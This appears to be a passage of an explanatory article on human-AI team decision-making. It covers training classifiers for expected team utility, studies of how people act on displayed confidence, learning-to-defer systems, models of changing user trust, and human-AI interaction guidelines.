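Let *q* be the probability the model gives to the correct answer. The training method adjusts the model to raise the average of this quantity:

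**expected team utility = (1 + β)*q* − β, if the model's confidence is at least *c***

**expected team utility = (1 + β)*a* − β − λ, if its confidence is lower**

The second line doesn't depend on the model's answer, so improving that answer doesn't raise the score unless confidence crosses the threshold. This also makes training hard to start, because a new model has low confidence in nearly all its answers and small changes to it don't affect the score. The researchers therefore started with a classifier they had already trained for accuracy.

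They tried the method on four real datasets and two artificial ones, with the same payoffs as in the example above. These are the results for linear classifiers, before and after the new training. "Realised payoff" is what the user would actually earn from the final decisions:

| Task | Accuracy | Expected team utility | Realised payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| FICO credit risk | 72.9% → 48.2% | 0.487 → 0.500 | 0.575 → 0.500 |
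| German credit | 75.4% → 73.9% | 0.529 → 0.529 | 0.594 → 0.575 |
| Reoffending | 66.9% → 49.9% | 0.485 → 0.500 | 0.520 → 0.500 |
| Hospital deaths | 88.1% → 87.7% | 0.694 → 0.760 | 0.800 → 0.765 |
| Two moons (artificial) | 88.5% → 86.5% | 0.687 → 0.766 | 0.790 → 0.784 |
| Scenario 1 (artificial) | 85.8% → 69.3% | 0.524 → 0.626 | 0.593 → 0.654 |

Expected utility rose on five of the six tasks, but realised payoff rose only on Scenario 1, which the researchers had built to resemble their drawing. Realised payoff fell on all four real tasks, and it fell on all four again with a small neural network.

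The gains on FICO and reoffending are not really gains from teamwork. The FICO model came to have low confidence in every case, so the user would always ignore it and earn 0.5, the same as a person working alone. The reoffending model seems to have done the same. Judged by realised payoff, both original models had been helping.

The gain in expected utility also depends on how accurate the user is and how high the stakes are. On FICO, the gain was 0.133 for a person who is right 80% of the time and 0.013 for one who is always right. On hospital deaths, it fell from 0.066 to zero as the penalty for a mistake, β, rose from 1 to 5. On German credit, it rose from zero to 0.118 over the same range of β, but the resulting expected utility was 0.485, still less than the person would achieve alone.

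### Why expected and realised payoffs disagree

Bansal and colleagues treat this as a common problem in machine learning, in which improving the quantity used for training doesn't improve the one that matters. The mismatch remained when they searched exhaustively through linear classifiers with two features, which ruled out one explanation, that training had got stuck.

The formula itself can produce it. If a model is 80% confident on each of ten cases and gets eight right, a user who accepts all ten answers earns (8 − 2)/10 = 0.6 per case. In the formula, *q* is 0.8 for the right answers and 0.2 for the wrong ones, so each right answer contributes 0.6, each wrong one contributes −0.6, and the average is only 0.36. That is less than the 0.5 for working alone, so the score improves if the model becomes too unsure for the user to accept its answers. It improves even more, to 0.6, if the model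 gives the same ten answers with 100% confidence.

By this calculation, optimizing for expected utility encourages a classifier to exaggerate its confidence, although Bansal and colleagues argue that it encourages well-calibrated confidence. Their retrained classifiers did make more high-confidence predictions. Exaggeration would most mislead a user who takes stated confidence at face value, as the method assumes users do.

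A better objective might not have gained much on these tasks. When the researchers searched the two-feature classifiers for the one with the highest realised payoff, the largest improvement on any real dataset was 0.007, and on two datasets the payoff fell slightly on new cases. They also computed every result from the assumed rule and did not test the models on people.

### Whether people act on stated confidence

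Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020), in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, asked 72 people to predict from census data whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. Participants made their own prediction and then chose between it and the AI's. Some also saw the AI's confidence, given as how many times out of ten it was right about similar people. These participants switched to the AI more often when its confidence was above 80%, while those who didn't see the confidence switched about equally often at every confidence level. Seeing the confidence had the same effect on participants who had to choose without seeing the AI's prediction.

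So people did act on confidence, roughly as the acceptance rule assumes. But showing them the AI's confidence didn't make their final predictions more accurate. The AI was right 75% of the time and people alone 65%, and the AI was more accurate at every level of confidence. When it was unsure, people tended to be wrong too, so if they rejected its advice, their own answer was even less likely to be right. When it was confident, people mostly agreed with it already.

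Someone who knows only that they are right 65% of the time overall would override an AI that is 55% confident, without realising that they do worse than 55% on such cases.

Results from later experiments are mixed on how much people use the AI's displayed confidence. In *Engaging with AI* (2025), showing confidence helped people follow the AI when it was right and rely on it less when it was wrong. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), a study of question answering, confidence did not strongly predict whether people switched to the AI's answer.

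People also weigh the advice against their own confidence. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) reports that each extra point of self-confidence lowered the odds of adopting a conflicting recommendation by about 42%. Participants were told that the AI had been right about 76% of the time, yet their own answers after seeing its recommendations were right only 49.8% of the time. If the AI did as well on these questions as on earlier ones, they would have done much better by accepting every recommendation.

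Li, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *As Confidence Aligns*, found that people's confidence in themselves moved towards the AI's stated confidence and could stay there after the AI was gone. Telling people whether each decision was correct reduced this effect. When users compare an overconfident model's reliability with their own, they might therefore misjudge both.

### Learning to correct a misleading confidence score

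Users may be able to learn that a model exaggerates. Li and Steyvers (2026), in *Learning to Trust*, had 200 people judge whether an AI had correctly said which colour of moving dot was most common. The numbers of dots were in fact equal, so participants had only the AI's stated confidence to go on. The AI was right half the time, and participants found out after each of 50 rounds whether their judgement was correct:

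| AI's stated confidence | Participants' accuracy, rounds 1–10 | Rounds 41–50 |
|---|---|---|
| Centred correctly | 62% | 86% |
| Too high | 55% | 87% |
| Too low | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed (higher when wrong) | 42% | 69% |

People learned to discount an overconfident AI almost as well as they learned to use a normal one, but reversed confidence was much harder to learn. In the reversed-confidence group, 44% of people were still right at most 60% of the time in the last 20 rounds, compared with less than 15% in each of the other groups.

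The task made learning unusually easy, since an ideal observer could have been right 97% of the time from the confidence score alone. A user who does learn also complicates team training. Someone who discovers that the model is right only 80% of the time when it reports 95% confidence will require a higher reported confidence before accepting its answer, so the developer has trained the model for a threshold that the user no longer applies.

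### Letting the system choose who decides

Learning to defer removes this choice from the user. The system makes the final decision on some cases and passes the others to a person. In an older approach, rejection learning, the model passes a case whenever its expected error exceeds a fixed penalty for passing. *Predict Responsibly* (Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, 2017) replaces this penalty with the person's expected error on the case. If a model is poor at detecting melanomas without pigment, rejection learning would pass those cases to the doctor, but the model should keep them if the doctor is even worse.

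Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, train a classifier together with a "rejector" that decides which cases to pass on. Together, the two should minimise

**system loss = P(the system keeps the case and errs) + P(it defers the case and the person errs)**

The best policy is to defer a case to the person when they are at least as likely as the classifier to get it right. This is the acceptance rule with no penalty for effort, although a developer can add one. But the system estimates the person's accuracy separately for each case, whereas Bansal and colleagues use one figure for all cases.

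Mozannar and Sontag train the classifier and the rule for deferring to the person together, by adding "defer" to the list of possible labels. If the person got a training case right, the system gets credit for either the right label or "defer". If the person got it wrong, the system gets credit only for the right label. The classifier can then concentrate on cases the person finds hard. With 2,000 training images and a simulated expert who could recognise five of ten kinds of object, this system was right 70.1% of the time. A system that learned separately to classify and to predict the expert's errors, then compared its confidence in each, was right 62.3% of the time.

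They also used labels that online workers had given to small photographs. The workers were right 95.2% of the time on average. The combined system was right 96.3% of the time. Its classifier labelled 52% of the images, with 99.2% accuracy, and deferred the rest to people. This roughly halved the human work and slightly improved accuracy, assuming people do as well on the deferred images as they did when labelling all of them.

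### What deferral spares the user, and what it needs

With deferral, a user doesn't have to learn the error boundary or interpret a confidence score, but nobody checks the many cases the system decides itself. If the Allegheny tool had closed low-scoring reports automatically, the call workers could not have screened in the families whose scores were wrongly low.

*Should I stay or should I show?* (2026) proposes a compromise in which the person makes every decision and the system chooses only what information to show them. This keeps the person's ability to override the system but gives up the time that deferral would save.

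Deferral also requires records of people's decisions on cases with known answers. These are scarce in bail and child protection, where many outcomes stay unknown. Mozannar and Sontag had workers' labels for only 5,000 photographs, so they trained a model to predict where workers would err on the other 50,000. Madras and colleagues suggest pooling records from many people. *L2CU* (2026) trains a model for each of several annotator profiles so that it can serve people who were not in the training data.

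Madras and colleagues tested their system only on simulated decision-makers. One had extra information about criminal defendants, but the researchers made it unreliable for younger defendants by randomly flipping 30% of its predictions about them. The system learned to defer fewer of the younger defendants' cases to it. A real person's weaknesses may not stay fixed, because the system's choice of which cases to defer can change how well people do on them.

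Pesenti, Teso and colleagues (2026), in *Too Much of the Same*, demonstrated this with 226 people who classified galaxies as smooth or not smooth. Each person saw 150 images from those that a deferral system had passed on, without feedback. The researchers varied the mix:

| Share of smooth galaxies | Accuracy on smooth galaxies |
|---|---|
| 10% | 79% |
| 50% | 72% |
| 90% | 62% |

People also did worse on the other kind of galaxy when it filled most of their set. Pesenti and colleagues suggest that participants expected a more even mix and began to doubt themselves after giving the same answer many times in a row. Their evidence for this is exploratory, and telling people about the mix might have prevented the problem.

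Such lopsided sets can arise from ordinary training. When the researchers made one kind of galaxy scarce in the training images, it made up between 67% and 91% of the deferred set, depending on the method. Suppose a developer's records come from an even mix and show that people classify 72% of smooth galaxies correctly. The system will then defer a smooth galaxy that it has a 68% chance of classifying correctly. But if nearly all the deferred images are smooth, people will get only 62% of them right, so the system should have classified that galaxy itself.

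The experiment had no group that saw the AI's answers and could override them, so it doesn't show whether deferral works better than leaving the choice to the user. A fair comparison would give both groups the same model and measure both their time and their mistakes. It should also include cases that the model gets wrong with high confidence, since only the group with overrides could catch those.

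### Training for a user whose trust can change

Amin, Yin and Khanna (2026), in *Align When They Want, Complement When They Need!*, leave the final decision to the user but drop the assumption that users follow confidence rationally. In their model, people keep the answers they are sure of. When they are unsure, they follow the AI with probability *r*, the share of their confident answers that the AI agrees with.

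An AI that is more accurate when people are unsure can still help them less if it often disagrees with their confident answers. Suppose people are right half the time when unsure, and follow the AI in those cases as often as it agrees with their confident answers. An AI that is right on 80% of the unsure cases and agrees with 90% of the confident answers raises their accuracy on the unsure cases to 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 77%. An AI that is right on 95% of the unsure cases but agrees with only 40% of the confident answers raises it to only 68%, because people usually ignore it.

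Amin and colleagues therefore train two models. One learns to agree with people where they are confident, and the other learns to be right where they are not. For each case, the user sees the answer of whichever model is more confident. The researchers tested this on pictures of everyday objects and dog breeds:

| AI | AI alone | Person with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Trained for accuracy | 69.9% | 69.1% |
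| One model trained for this kind of user | 65.0% | 70.9% |
| Two models | 82.6% | 75.1% |

The simulated people, based on labels for 500 images, were right 65.1% of the time alone, though they followed the same rule for *r* that the training assumed. The two-model system was much more accurate alone than with its users, who would have been right most often if they had accepted every answer. The model that learns to agree with people also learns their mistakes. This does no harm in the simulation, where confident people ignore advice anyway, but a real user might reconsider after a disagreement.

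The value of *r* depends on the AI's overall behaviour and doesn't change from one case to the next. Li and Steyvers provide a model of a user who learns as they go. It uses log-odds, the natural logarithm of the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong:

**log-odds of the user's belief = *b* + *w* × log-odds of the AI's stated confidence**

Here *b* is general trust and *w* is how strongly the user responds to stated confidence. After each outcome, both change by an amount that depends on how far the belief was from the result. On average, people started with *b* = 0.6 and *w* = 0.69, so they took a stated 90% to mean about 89%. If the AI then gets an answer wrong after stating 90% confidence, and the user updates at a rate of 0.1, *b* falls to 0.51 and *w* to 0.49. This mainly lowers trust in confident answers. The user now takes a stated 90% to mean about 83%, while their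 reading of a stated 50% falls only from 65% to 62%.

The model predicted 75% of participants' individual judgements. A developer could use it as a simulated user in training, so that the classifier's training score depends on what people will believe after 50 cases. But the model learns only about the AI's confidence score, so it can't represent someone who notices that the AI fails on older patients.

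Some researchers have trained systems with the user's learning as a goal. *Should I stay or should I show?* (Buçinca and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that chooses when to offer a recommendation, an explanation or nothing. It can be optimized for immediate accuracy, the person's learning, or both. The person learns about the task itself, so they might make better judgments without knowing any more about where the AI fails.

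### What interface guidelines cover

Designers who can't retrain a model can still change how they present it to users. *Guidelines for Human-AI Interaction* (Amershi, Weld and colleagues, 2019) proposes 18 guidelines for doing this. The first two, as listed in a summary of the same title by Al Ameedi (2020), are to make clear what the system can do and how well it can do it. Onboarding is one way to follow them. The tenth, "scope services when in doubt", is similar in intent to deferral.

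Two of the seven guidelines that Microsoft groups under "Over time" apply directly to updates that change where a model fails: "Update and adapt cautiously" and "Notify users about changes". A message that a new version is more accurate would satisfy the wording of the second, but if a classifier has begun to fail on elderly patients, the doctor using it needs to be told so.

Another guideline in the group, "Learn from user behavior", is about what the system learns. None of the seven headings mentions what users have learned about the system's errors. This omission matters most when a designer follows several guidelines at once. A classifier that retrains every week on its users' overrides would learn from their behaviour, but each new version could introduce errors in cases they had stopped checking.
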